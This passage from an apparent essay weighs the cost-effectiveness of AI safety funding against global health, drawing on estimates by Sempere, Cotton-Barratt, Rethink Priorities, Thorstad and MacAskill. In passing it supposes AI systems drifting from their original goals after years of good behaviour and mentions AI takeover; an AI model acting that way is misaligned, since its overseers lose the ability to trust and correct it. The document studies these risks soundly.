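Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds* takes this approach to AI safety research. Sempere found the whole community's effect easier to grasp than one researcher's. He guessed that the community had reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, and that it had 300 to 10,000 members, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and had worked for three to seven years on average. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the community was smaller and had achieved more, which would make risk reduction cheaper. But it also suspected that each person cost more, which would have the opposite effect.

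The median result was about $27 million per basis point, or 37 basis points per $1 billion. The average cost was $94 billion per basis point, because in some of the simulated cases the community achieved almost nothing. The average reduction was 136 basis points per $1 billion, or about $7 million per basis point. Both averages are correct, although they differ by a factor of more than 10,000. A funder with a fixed sum to give wants to know how many basis points it should expect to buy, so it should average basis points per dollar rather than dollars per basis point. That average depends heavily on the optimistic end of the range, and Sempere's 2% was just what he considered a reasonable upper bound.

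Dividing a field's total effect by its total cost also gives the value of the average dollar rather than the next one. After a reader raised this problem, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* added a correction based on how much less the field would achieve if it were half the size. The correction assumes that each additional researcher adds a fixed percentage less than the one before. If half the field would achieve 80% as much as the whole, the next researcher adds about 18% as much as the average one. Applying that ratio would cut Sempere's median from 37 basis points per $1 billion to about 7.

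### A prior for problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a method that doesn't require a view of what the field has achieved. He assumes that a problem has a fixed difficulty, which is the total amount people must spend to solve it, and that spending any less achieves nothing.

His method is for problems whose difficulty nobody knows even to an order of magnitude. As a rough test, there should be no amount X such that the difficulty has more than a 30% chance of lying between X and 10X. Someone this ignorant should spread their probability smoothly over orders of magnitude, and the simplest approximation is to spread it evenly. The difficulty is then as likely to lie between $1 billion and $10 billion as between $10 billion and $100 billion. If x is the lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest, the chance of success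 by the time total spending reaches z is:

*chance of success = ln(z ÷ x) ÷ ln(y ÷ x)*

Every doubling of total spending adds the same chance of success, because doubling z always adds the same amount to its logarithm. Going from $10 billion to $20 billion helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion, but costs ten times more. With these logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is roughly inversely proportional to the amount already spent.

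If spending has reached z without success, the funder can rule out every difficulty below z. The chance of success per extra dollar becomes:

*1 ÷ (z × ln(y ÷ z))*

In a field that has spent $1 billion and might need up to $1 trillion, the next $1 billion has about a 10% chance of producing the solution. If the field has already spent $10 billion without finding it, the chance is about 2%.

The upper limit y is the hardest number to guess, but the estimate isn't very sensitive to it. Raising y from 100 to a million times current spending cuts the chance per dollar by only a factor of three. Cotton-Barratt concludes that tractability rarely changes an estimate by more than a factor of ten or so, provided that the problem is soluble and might turn out to be easy. These conditions exclude building a perpetual motion machine, which is impossible, and sending people to other stars, which could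 not turn out to be easy. But people who disagree about AI safety often disagree about whether it meets them.

A funder can't be sure from a failed project which kind of problem it faces. In *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu 2026), the solver has to judge whether each failure is due to a bad idea or a hard problem. If a leading safety technique fails because the problem is hard, all the other approaches look less promising too, but they are as promising as before if it fails because the idea was bad.

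A 10% chance of solving AI safety for $1 billion would be 50 times better than the running example. Much of the difference comes from other people's spending. As Cotton-Barratt notes in his follow-up, extra money often just brings forward a solution that others would have found later. On this basis, he estimated that a dollar spent on fusion research returns about $22. He assumed that the world spends $5 billion a year on this research, that success would be worth $1 trillion a year, and that the chance of success is 50% by the time total spending has grown 100-fold.

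For AI, an earlier solution only helps if dangerous systems would otherwise have arrived first. If others spend $5 billion a year on safety, an extra $1 billion brings the solution forward by about ten weeks. If dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, the chance that it arrives in those ten weeks is 1%. If there is also a 50% chance that anyone finds a solution within the 20 years and a 40% chance that developers adopt it, the money removes about 0.2% of the risk, as in the running example. These inputs are guesses, and a funder could defend a result several times higher or lower. If others spent only $1 billion a year, the same grant would remove about 1%.

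Cotton-Barratt later extended the argument from single problems to whole fields. Logarithmic returns are a common assumption elsewhere, although a commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* said that he and his colleagues had used them only for roughly the first $3 billion of AI safety spending. Michael Dickens argued in 2016 that work on existential risk had no detectable diminishing returns, according to *Diminishing returns*, an Effective Altruism Forum reference entry. The field was tiny then, so his argument is little guide to the returns on the next billion dollars.

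### Published estimates

Most published figures are absolute reductions in risk, measured in basis points per $1 billion spent. In the running example, which counts only people now alive, a programme has to reduce the risk by 0.31 basis points per $1 billion to match the health programmes.

Some of these figures are funding bars, meaning the most a funder would pay for a given reduction in risk. The guess of $100 million to $1 billion per basis point comes from the 2021 discussion, and its high end matches the running example. Linch, who posed the question, was comfortable paying the lower price (10 basis points per $1 billion) but leaned against paying the higher one. Linch worked backwards from a project that people had recently become willing to fund. Another participant got 3 to 30 basis points by starting from a guess that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly supports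 AI safety, were 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as global health grants. The participant called this method wrong, and a funder choosing between AI safety and global health can't use it because it assumes how the two compare.

Duffy (2023), a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, instead modelled 12 hypothetical projects costing $100 million each. For each project, she chose the chance that it would have any effect, the chance that the effect would be good, and how much a good effect would reduce the risk. She found that a project needed to remove about 1.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion to be ten times as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, counting everyone who will live in the next 120 to 180 years. She considered it implausible in most cases that a project would remove 50 or more basis points per $1 billion.

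Her colleagues at Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which uses simulation to compare health, animal and existential-risk projects. Its default AI "megaproject" costs $8 billion to $20 billion and has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 30% chance that the effect is harmful. A commenter on the model put the overall result at a reduction of about 0.6% in existential risk over the next century. If that means percentage points, the project would remove 3 to 7.5 basis points of risk per $1 billion. *Thresholds* converts the same figures to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, but the correct range is $133 million to $333 million.

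| Estimate | Basis points per $1 billion | Chance of no effect | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffy, most conservative project | 0.2 | 80% | 9% |
| Duffy, likely to have an effect but often harmful | 1.5 | 10% | 41% |
| Duffy, likely to have an effect and seldom harmful | 1.6 | 10% | 9% |
| Duffy, optimistic project | 7.2 | 10% | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, AI megaproject | 3 to 7.5 | 97.3% | 0.8% |
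| *Thresholds*, median for the AI safety community | 37 | not modelled | not modelled |

Only Duffy's most conservative project in the table falls short of 0.31. This offers limited reassurance, because the estimates are not independent and several come from the same small circle of people. Rethink's developers could not agree on default values for their model and told users to put "very little trust" in those values. Duffy assumed that every project does good on average and that harm, when it occurs, is smaller than the benefit of success.

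A funder also can't combine these figures with its own probability of catastrophe, because each figure already includes the estimator's probability. An estimator who thinks the risk is 20% and that $1 billion removes one basis point is assuming that the money removes 0.05% of the risk. A funder who accepts the 0.05% but puts the risk at 5% should expect $1 billion to remove only a quarter of a basis point, which is below break-even.

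### Why probability and tractability need a joint estimate

When users complained that a 3% chance of success was too low for a project costing at least $8 billion, a Rethink researcher replied that money matters little if the technical problems are very hard, since no amount may solve them, or if they are easy, since someone will probably solve them anyway. Even if their difficulty is somewhere in between, getting developers and governments to adopt a solution could be extremely difficult.

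The risk is therefore likely to be highest where each dollar removes the smallest share of it. A funder who is unsure which world it lives in might consider two equally likely possibilities:

| World | Risk | Share of the risk that $1 billion removes | Absolute reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is fairly easy to control | 2% | 1% | 2 basis points |
| AI is hard to control | 50% | 0.1% | 5 basis points |
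| Average | 26% | 0.55% | 3.5 basis points |

The expected reduction in risk is 3.5 basis points. If the funder instead averages risk and tractability separately and multiplies the two averages (26% by 0.55%), it gets 14 basis points. This estimate is four times too high because it applies the easy world's higher tractability to the hard world's higher risk.

The funder would have to use a tractability of about 0.13% to get the right answer from an average risk of 26%. This is much closer to the figure for the hard world because most of the risk is there. The estimate should therefore depend mainly on how far money can reduce the risk in worlds where catastrophe is a serious threat, and evidence that safety research would go well in an easy world should change it very little.

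With the same numbers, learning that AI is hard to control almost doubles the funder's estimate of the risk, from 26% to 50%, but raises the value of its grants by only 43%, from 3.5 basis points to 5.

Risk and tractability don't always move in opposite directions. Risk can be high because nobody has taken cheap precautions, and then money may be very effective. A negative correlation can also strengthen the case for spending. Jones finds that mitigation isn't worth its cost mainly when the risk is low and the ways of reducing it are ineffective, and a negative correlation makes that combination less likely. However, the Rethink Priorities model draws each input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that the correlations it leaves out could reverse the model's rankings.

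### Correcting for noisy estimates

Even a careful estimate of this kind could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. A funder that picks the project with the highest estimate out of many will also tend to pick one that has been overestimated, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Linch suspected that the project behind the $100 million bar had been overestimated in this way and adjusted for it.

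Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued in the charity's early years that donors should correct for this by combining each estimate with a prior, in this case the range of cost-effectiveness they would have expected before seeing the calculation. The arithmetic is easiest in orders of magnitude, so that an estimate of 100 times the near-term bar counts as two. If the prior and the error both follow a bell curve on this scale, the funder should move from the centre of the prior towards the estimate by this fraction of the distance:

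*weight = prior spread² ÷ (prior spread² + error²)*

If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the prior is centred on the bar with a standard deviation of half an order, the estimate gets a weight of 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 0.2. An estimate two orders of magnitude above the bar then shrinks to 0.4 orders above it, or about 2.5 times the bar. If the prior's standard deviation is one order instead, the weight is 0.5 and the result is ten times the bar.

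The running example, at $31 per life-year against a bar of $100, starts at only 3.2 times the bar.

| Centre of the prior | Spread of the prior | An estimate of 100 times the bar becomes | An estimate of 3.2 times the bar becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bar | Half an order | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| The bar | One order | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| A tenth of the bar | Half an order | 0.4 times | 0.2 times |
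| A tenth of the bar | One order | 3.2 times | 0.6 times |

If the prior centres on the bar, the correction shrinks the advantage of AI safety but cannot reverse it. That choice of centre seems hard to justify, because the bar reflects the best health programmes GiveWell could find after years of searching, and a typical untested programme is probably worse. With a prior centred on a tenth of the bar, the running example no longer clears the bar under either spread, and with the narrower one even an estimate of 100 times the bar is too low.

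A supporter of AI safety can fairly object that this conclusion depends mostly on the narrow prior. If the prior has a spread of half an order of magnitude around the bar, about one programme in 30,000 should be at least 100 times better than the bar, compared with about one in 44 if the spread is a full order of magnitude. Experience with health charities can't settle which spread is right for programmes that try to prevent catastrophes, which affect far more people at once. The wider prior seems more reasonable here, but a funder who uses it still has to cut an estimate of 100 times the bar to 10 times.

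The correction also reduces the effect of revised estimates. If a new calculation doubles the estimated value of a grant, the corrected value rises by 41% with the wider prior and only 15% with the narrower one. This is sensible when the new calculation is another noisy guess. If the funder has solid evidence that the risk has doubled, it should also move the centre of the prior.

### What extra money can buy

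Tractability can change within a year or two. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) says that by early 2025 more capable AI was making empirical safety work more tractable. It says the field had useful research to pursue and mainly needed more funding and talent. The grant-maker more than tripled its technical safety funding that year. This is a funder's judgement about its own field, not a measurement, but the chief executive admits that he once doubted both the importance and the tractability of the work. The probability of catastrophe and the tractability of reducing it may also have risen together, since the same advances in AI that helped safety researchers gave people more reason to worry.

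By 2026 money was no longer the main constraint for the largest funders. In a recruitment post that May, staff at Coefficient Giving wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that most of the money was held up because only a tiny number of people could find and vet grants. They expected a new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, giving an extra $1 billion a year would take 10 to 33 new grantmakers. The organisation said it often hired fewer than it had planned.

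Founders for new organisations are also scarce. The staff listed projects they thought someone needed to start, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies. Because many gaps had drawn no good applications, they increasingly chose a gap, recruited a founder and helped set up the project themselves. This takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. The chief executive wrote that many of the best grants had begun this way and ended up far above the funding bar. Dividing the benefit of such a grant by its dollar cost credits the money with results that also depended on the work of staff and founders.

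A commenter who sometimes makes grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another AI safety funder, found the shortage hard to believe. He named five established organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and pointed out that his fund gave away millions after a month or two of part-time investigation. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that some organisations wanted to rely less on one funder, some were waiting for a review, and others could do good with more money but not enough to meet the bar. The last reason matters most for tractability, because it means that these organisations could use more money but the figures for past grants overstate how much good the next dollar would do there.

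For the hypothetical funder, tractability therefore depends on how much money its staff can place well. If that is only $300 million of its $1 billion this year, it should expect its AI safety grants to reduce the risk by 0.3 basis points, not one. It can save the rest for later, but money spent after dangerous systems arrive will not reduce this risk.

### Whether safety funding does harm

Other critics share Dickens's view that safety work may have raised the risk. *Thresholds* gives the example of the rationality community, an intellectual movement that took an early interest in AI risk and played a part in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Warnings that AI could be extremely powerful may have attracted people who wanted that power, and the success of these companies drew imitators. A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks* doubted that past efforts, apart from building up the field,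 had done more good than harm. Another commenter, on the Coefficient Giving post, called the organisation's earlier grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight".

Sempere offers three replies. A funder can stick to work with little potential for harm, such as interpretability (the study of how AI models work internally), though this doesn't stop safety work from drawing attention to AI's power. It can accept some chance of harm and subtract the expected harm from the work's expected value. Or it can argue that the world already knows AI is powerful, so more attention no longer makes much difference.

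The last reply is convincing about attention in 2026, whatever the effect was in 2015. But it doesn't address Dickens's objection that safety research makes AI easier to sell, which applies to future grants as much as past ones. A funder who takes that objection seriously should prefer work that companies can't easily use to improve their products, such as independent audits.

A funder can at least work out how large a chance of harm it could accept. Suppose the running example's $1 billion removes one basis point of risk if it succeeds and adds one if it backfires. The programme still beats the health programmes if the chance of backfiring is below 34%. If the harm would be half as large as the benefit, the limit rises to 46%. But a funder who thinks safety work is as likely to hurt as to help, and by as much, should give it nothing, however probable catastrophe is.

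## How much future is at stake, and when a higher risk does not raise the value of reducing it

The worked example valued a catastrophe at 320 billion life-years, the time that people now alive have left. Long-termists think this leaves out nearly everything that matters. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a war that kills everyone would be many times worse than one that kills 99% of humanity, because it would also prevent all the lives that would have followed. If eight billion people were alive at any one time for another million years, they would live 8,000 trillion life-years, 25,000 times the figure in the worked example. The cost of AI safety would then fall from $31 per life-year to about an eighth of a cent, which is lower than any health programme could achieve.

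That calculation assumes that humanity survives the whole million years once it is past the danger from AI. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that ignoring the background risk of extinction from other causes inflates such estimates. Another error he identifies is neglecting population dynamics. Current demographic models project a shrinking population.

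### When every century is as dangerous as this one

In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad starts from a model by Toby Ord. In this model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*, and nothing of value follows extinction.

If humanity survives this century, it gets *v* for this century, then *v* for the next with probability 1 − *r*, and so on:

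*value of surviving this century = v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + … = v ÷ r*

A programme that removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*. Its value is therefore:

*gain = f × r × (v ÷ r) = f × v*

If AI is the only existential risk and it recurs at the same level every century, learning that it is twice as high does not raise the value of removing a given fraction of this century's risk. The same fractional cut removes twice as many percentage points, but survivors can expect a future half as long. For example, halving a 20% risk removes ten percentage points, and survivors can expect five centuries, so the cut is worth half a century. Halving a 2% risk is worth the same, because it removes one point and survivors can expect 50 centuries.

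AI safety can still be a good buy. In the running example, $1 billion removes 0.2% of the risk. A century with eight billion people alive contains 800 billion life-years, so the money buys 1.6 billion of them at about 63 cents each, whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Thorstad argues against the claim that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, and in this model even removing all of this century's risk is worth only one more century.

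The cancellation is also incomplete if AI is only one source of existential risk. Ord puts the total existential risk this century at one in six and the risk from AI at about 10%, or 60% of the total. If the AI risk doubled permanently to 20%, it would be 75% of a total of about 27%. Removing a given fraction of the AI risk would then be worth a quarter more, even though the AI risk had doubled.

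In other versions of the model, a higher risk lowers the value of reducing it. A funder that pays per basis point gets *v* ÷ *r* for each unit of risk removed, so a basis point is worth half as much when the permanent risk doubles. If later centuries are more valuable, survival is worth more, but a high permanent risk also destroys more value. Thorstad finds that if value grows in proportion to the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth five present centuries when the risk is 2% per century and half a century when it is 20%. If value grows with the square of the number of centuries, the gains are 495 and 4.5 present centuries. If every century has the same value, even a programme that cut the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth five-ninths of a century at a 20% risk.

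### When the danger is temporary

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that civilisations with powerful technology pass through a dangerous period, and that some of them survive it. The time of perils hypothesis is that humanity is in such a period now, and that existential risk is high but will fall to a very low level if humanity gets through it.

Suppose the risk is *r* this century and *q* in every later one. The programme still raises the chance of survival by *f* × *r*, but survivors now face the lower risk, so surviving is worth *v* ÷ *q*:

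*gain = f × r × v ÷ q*

If *r* is 10% and *q* is 0.1%, survivors can expect 1,000 centuries and the gain is 100 × *f* × *v*, a hundred times the gain under constant risk. Doubling *r* alone doubles the gain, but doubling both *r* and *q* leaves it unchanged. So in this model, news that AI is more dangerous raises the long-termist share only to the extent that the extra danger is temporary.

Nobody knows whether the current level of risk is temporary, so the funder has to average over the possibilities. In the table below, the risk either falls to 0.1% after this century or stays at its current level permanently. The gains are multiples of *f* × *v*.

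| Chance that the risk falls | Gain if this century's risk is 10% | Gain if it is 20% | Effect of doubling the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1% | 2.0 | 3.0 | up by half |
| 10% | 10.9 | 20.9 | almost doubles |
| 50% | 50.5 | 100.5 | almost doubles |
| 100% | 100 | 200 | doubles |

A funder that maximises expected value can thus think the time of perils hypothesis is probably false and still respond to news about the risk much as if it were true. If the hypothesis has a 10% chance of being true, the few scenarios with a long, safe future account for more than nine-tenths of the expected value. Funders who refuse to act on small probabilities will give those scenarios less weight.

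The news may also change the chance that the danger will pass. If the risk this century doubles to 20% but the chance of later safety halves to 5%, the gain is still about 11. A discovery that AI systems tend to drift from their original goals after years of good behaviour might have both effects, raising our estimate of the current risk and lowering our estimate of the chance of lasting safety. Evidence that one generation of systems is hard to control, but that later ones will be easier, would raise the value of safety work.

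The period of danger could last more than one century. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk when the risk is 20% a century until the danger ends. The results are in units of the present century's value. If the risk stayed constant forever, the value would be 0.1.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
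|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

When a period of danger is long, a higher risk can be a reason to spend less on reducing it. Suppose the risk falls to 0.1% once the danger ends. If the danger lasts two centuries, doubling the risk in that period from 10% to 20% raises the value of the programme by 78%. If it lasts ten centuries, the same doubling lowers the value by about 30%, because humanity becomes much less likely to reach the safe period.

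### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

The most optimistic published case is probably Carl Shulman's, quoted in the EA Forum's *Time of perils*. He thinks the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He expects wealth and technology to protect people from natural disasters, cheap detection and sterilisation to stop engineered diseases, and neutral countries to be able to survive a nuclear winter. He also expects local production to make it easier to rebuild after a disruption, and settlements in space to survive disasters on Earth. Finally, aligned AI, meaning AI whose goals fit those of its developers or of humanity, could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years and block threats from other AI.

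Thorstad replies that the usual reason for thinking risk is high now is that people have invented technologies of unprecedented destructive power. Future technologies will be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. Anyone who expects risk to fall needs to explain why people will get much better at managing such technologies. Thorstad examines three explanations.

One argument that existential risk will fall is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad finds this argument short on detail, and he tries to limit how much one kind of wisdom could help. If every country acted for all of humanity instead of its own citizens, the largest countries, each with at least 5% of the world's people, would care about at most 20 times as many people. Reducing risk could then be up to 20 times as important to them, but he thinks the hypothesis that risk will fall sharply needs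 a far larger change.

Leopold Aschenbrenner offers another explanation, an economic one, in which risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose, so a society that allocates its resources optimally moves workers and research into safety. Under a range of assumptions, this eventually drives risk towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available but doubts that consumption is what makes AI or engineered diseases dangerous. The danger comes from technology, which also provides the tools for safety. A method of deflecting asteroids, for example, could be used to aim one at Earth. Safety is also a global public good, so countries have good reason to let others pay for it and may never spend the optimal amount.

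Space settlement is the weakest of the three. It would protect people against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts the total risk from natural causes at about one in 10,000 this century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from an AI able to take control of Earth. Settlements many light years apart might be safer, but humanity will not have them for millennia.

### Whether AI would end the danger

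Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the time of perils because it raises too many questions for one paper, but it is the central case for this funder. The danger from AI may be limited to a single transition, unlike dangers that recur for as long as people exist. If people build one system that stays aligned and prevents others from building a dangerous one, they may not have to solve the problem again.

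David Bernard's *Charting the precipice* (Rethink Priorities) breaks this argument into 18 premises and concludes that it is reasonable to think they are unlikely to all be true. If the premises were independent and each had a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 0.56%. At 50% each, it would be 0.00038%. Bernard offers these figures only as an illustration. The premises are not all strictly necessary, and some tend to be true together.

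A funder should not multiply its estimates by the chance of all 18. The first six concern how high the risk is now, which the funder has already estimated, and others concern ethics or how good the future would be. Only five are about whether the risk will fall:

- Aligned AI is capable enough to solve the other existential risks.
- It also prevents misaligned AI.
- It stays aligned indefinitely.
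- No bad actor ever controls an AI that simply does what its operator wants.
- There are no unknown dangers that it fails to handle.

If the five are independent, the chance that all are true is 24% at 75% each and 3% at 50% each. The true figure should be higher than independence implies, because an AI able to prevent engineered pandemics is probably also able to stop a rival AI.

Still, Rethink Priorities raises serious doubts about individual premises. In biology, attackers may have a lasting advantage over defenders, and the surveillance needed to stop them could be politically unacceptable. AI could make wars between great powers more likely by speeding up arms races. Developers might also have to make their systems less capable to keep them aligned, and so less able to deal with other dangers.

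A funder could reasonably put the chance that AI brings lasting safety anywhere from a few per cent to 50%. Under the earlier table's assumptions, a 3% chance makes risk reduction about four times as valuable as it would be under constant risk, and a 24% chance makes it about 25 times as valuable. Small changes in today's risk matter less than this difference, so research into whether AI safety would last may be more useful to the funder than another survey about the probability of catastrophe.

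### Risk paths and growth

*Technical Report*, which Muñoz Morán wrote for Rethink Priorities, extends Thorstad's model. The extended model works in years instead of centuries and lets the user choose how risk changes, how the value of the future grows and how long an intervention lasts. In one example, existential risk is 20% over the next century and then 0.01% a year. An action that halves the risk for five years is worth 28.6 years of a world like today's. If the higher risk lasted forever, the same action would be worth about 2.5 years.

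For the main comparison, he used an intervention that removes a ten-thousandth of the existing risk. The results below assume its effect lasts five years. "Two great filters" means two dangerous periods, each followed by a safer one. Cubic growth is a common way to model expansion into space, and logistic growth is rapid at first and then levels off at a cap.

| Path of the risk | Value stays constant | Cubic growth | Logistic growth |
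|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.4 hours | 0.34 years | 180 years |
| Time of perils | 3.2 days | 54,600 years | 8,620 years |
| Two great filters | 2.7 days | 44,100 years | 6,990 years |
| Exponentially falling | 4.6 hours | 0.56 years | 203 years |

Each entry is how long a world like that of 2023 would have to last to produce the same value. If value stays constant, the intervention is 18 times as valuable under the time of perils as under constant risk. With cubic growth, it is about 160,000 times as valuable. The intervention is therefore enormously valuable only if risk falls and the future is also enormous. Thorstad urges caution about cubic growth, since people would have to start expanding soon, in every direction at once, and continue for many centuries.

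A second period of high risk lowers the value of reducing risk by just under a fifth. The possibility that the danger returns therefore matters, but the loss is small as long as humanity has a good chance of surviving the second period too. A gradual fall in risk barely raises the value under the default settings, although the model stops after 120,000 years and may understate it in this case.

An intervention is also about ten times as valuable if its effect lasts 50 years instead of five. Muñoz Morán doubts that many interventions last longer than 50 years, because politics and technology change and somebody else might have done the same thing a few years later. A funder should therefore be wary of paying for an AI law as though it would protect people for a century, since the next government could repeal it.

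### Whether survivors get an average future

These models assume that a world saved from extinction has the same prospects as other surviving worlds. Vasco Grilo disputes this. Nearly all of the future's expected value comes from a small chance of astronomically good outcomes. Preventing extinction makes worthless futures less likely, but it need not make the astronomically good ones much more likely. He expects the probability taken from worthless futures to move mostly to slightly better ones, such as, in the extreme case, a future where the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

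Grilo compares this to a pen that goes missing from a desk. After ten minutes it could in principle be 180 million kilometres away, but it is far more likely to be in the house. He also points out that when researchers can measure an intervention's effects, those effects usually fade within decades. He considers this strong evidence against effects that last for millions of years, and thinks that simply defining existential risk reduction as a permanent improvement assumes the conclusion.

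The main reply is that some dangers are all or nothing. A healthy 22-year-old who can escape a desert island only by spending a dangerous week on a raft will probably live for decades if the journey succeeds. Saving that person therefore adds a normal lifespan, not just another week. Whether humanity is in a similar position depends on what AI and other technologies are like, and evidence about them should count for more than a general prior that effects fade.

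I find that the reply succeeds against the general argument but leaves a narrower version standing.

A world that only just avoids extinction may be worse run than most, and so more likely to fail later. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026) gives an example with two equally likely kinds of world. In the well-run kind, the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and worlds that survive achieve 19% of the value of the best feasible future. In the badly run kind, the risk is 38%, and worlds that survive achieve 1%. The average value across the two kinds, given survival, is 10%. But 95% of the worlds that a successful intervention saves are badly run, so the average saved future is worth only 1.9%, about a fifth as much.

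If Grilo is largely right, the case for funding depends on how much longer a saved world lasts. In the running example, $1 billion reduces the risk by one basis point. If each world saved gets just one more century, that is 80 million expected life-years at $12.50 each, which still beats the health programmes. If it gets only one more year, each life-year costs $1,250, which does not beat them. In both cases the value does rise in proportion to today's risk, because what survivors gain no longer depends on the risk in later centuries.

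### Survival or a better future

If the future may be poor even when humanity survives, a funder could try to improve it instead of raising the chance of survival. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, argues that this deserves about as much priority as survival. He approximates the value of the future as the chance that humanity survives this century multiplied by how good the future would then be, measured as a share of the best feasible future. With an 80% chance of survival and a future worth 10% of the best, eliminating all the risk would add two percentage points of value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 points, 36 times as much. Raising the quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

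In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, MacAskill estimates the risk at a little below 20%, including all futures of nearly zero value, not just extinction. The comparison depends heavily on that estimate. In the table below, surviving futures are worth 10% as much as the best future, and gains are in percentage points of the best future's value.

| Existential risk this century | Gain from removing 1% of the risk | Gain from closing 1% of the gap in quality | Ratio |
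|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.891 | 891 |
| 5% | 0.005 | 0.855 | 171 |
| 20% | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.45 | 9 |

If the estimated risk of AI catastrophe rises from 5% to 20%, work on survival becomes four times as valuable, and work on improving the future if we survive loses about a sixth of its value. A higher estimate therefore favours spending more of the long-termist budget on survival. A lower one favours shifting money within that budget towards improving the future, but is not by itself a reason to move money to global health.

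The ratios only describe how much there is to gain. MacAskill guesses that work on quality is also 10 to 100 times more neglected, but says that if his case fails, the reason is probably tractability. A company can fund alignment research on its own, whereas rules about the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space need wide agreement. Some of these questions may arise only after AI has transformed research, which could make early work irrelevant. If powerful AI arrives within three years, a new field may not have time to achieve anything. MacAskill is more hopeful about neglected work with near deadlines, such as preventing military coups that use AI.

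During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* (17 to 23 March 2025), people argued about the same choice: whether the next dollar or worker does more good by preventing extinction or by improving futures in which "we" survive. In the *Discussion Thread*, several participants thought improving the future was more important but much harder. One added that most moral views favour preventing extinction, while a future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad today. Others thought the future might contain more suffering than happiness, perhaps because people would treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals, in which case raising the chance of survival could do harm.

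Much of the disagreement was about definitions. The organisers defined "we" as intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI that killed everyone and spread through space might count as survival. One participant ignored this definition because they found it too far from the ordinary meaning. Another thought that most work on AI risk was about the quality of the future, since an AI takeover would usually leave some intelligence in existence. A contributor writing as jackva objected that few interventions predictably affect only survival or only the quality of the future, so the debate was of little practical use. This objection is strong for AI, because research that gives AI systems better goals could both prevent a takeover and improve the future that follows.

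A funder can't use MacAskill's model to decide how much to give to work on survival or on the quality of the future instead of health. The model treats the chance of surviving later centuries as a constant. That constant cancels out when the funder compares survival work with quality work, but not when the funder compares either with malaria prevention. If the risk stays at 10% a century, even a lasting improvement in how people govern AI would do good for only about ten centuries on average.

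## Turning value per dollar into a share of the budget

In the running example, a life-year costs $31 through AI safety and $100 through the health programmes. These prices apply only to the next dollar spent, and the price in AI safety rises as the funder spends more there, so the current gap does not by itself justify putting the whole $1 billion into AI safety.

### Why the better cause does not take everything

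*Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) explains the rule with a grantmaker who wants to save children's lives and can pay for malaria programmes in sub-Saharan Africa or cancer treatment in the United States. Malaria killed about 387,000 people under 20 in sub-Saharan Africa in 2019, while cancers killed about 7,420 in all high-income countries. Preventive malaria drugs cost $5 to $6.50 per child a year. The grantmaker should therefore start with the best malaria opportunities, then fund both causes once the next dollar spent on malaria saves no more lives than a dollar spent on cancer.

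A large funder should do the same with AI safety and health, moving money towards the better cause until the next dollar would do equal good in either. AI safety should get the whole budget only if even the last dollar would do more good there than in health. Oehlsen notes that no existing philanthropy is rich enough to exhaust the advantage of malaria work over cancer treatment. But AI safety is a much smaller field. Four large funders listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin* expected to give it a total of about $1.7 billion in 2026, so another $1 billion would noticeably change what the next dollar can buy.

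Coefficient Giving, Oehlsen's employer, applies the rule within its health and economic programmes, but it divides money between those programmes and catastrophic risks partly by deliberately allocating shares to different moral views. The hypothetical funder measures both causes in life-years, so it can apply the rule to the whole budget.

A small donor's gift barely changes the value of the next dollar. If a field spends $1 billion a year and returns are logarithmic, a $10,000 gift lowers that value by about 0.001%. The donor therefore does the most good by giving the whole amount to the better option, even if it is only slightly better. In *Donation-Splitting*, Freitas-Groff accepts this argument but splits his own donations for reasons that don't depend on diminishing returns. He wanted to show confidence in organisations he worked with, be a reliable donor to another, and use the rest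 for a one-off political opportunity.

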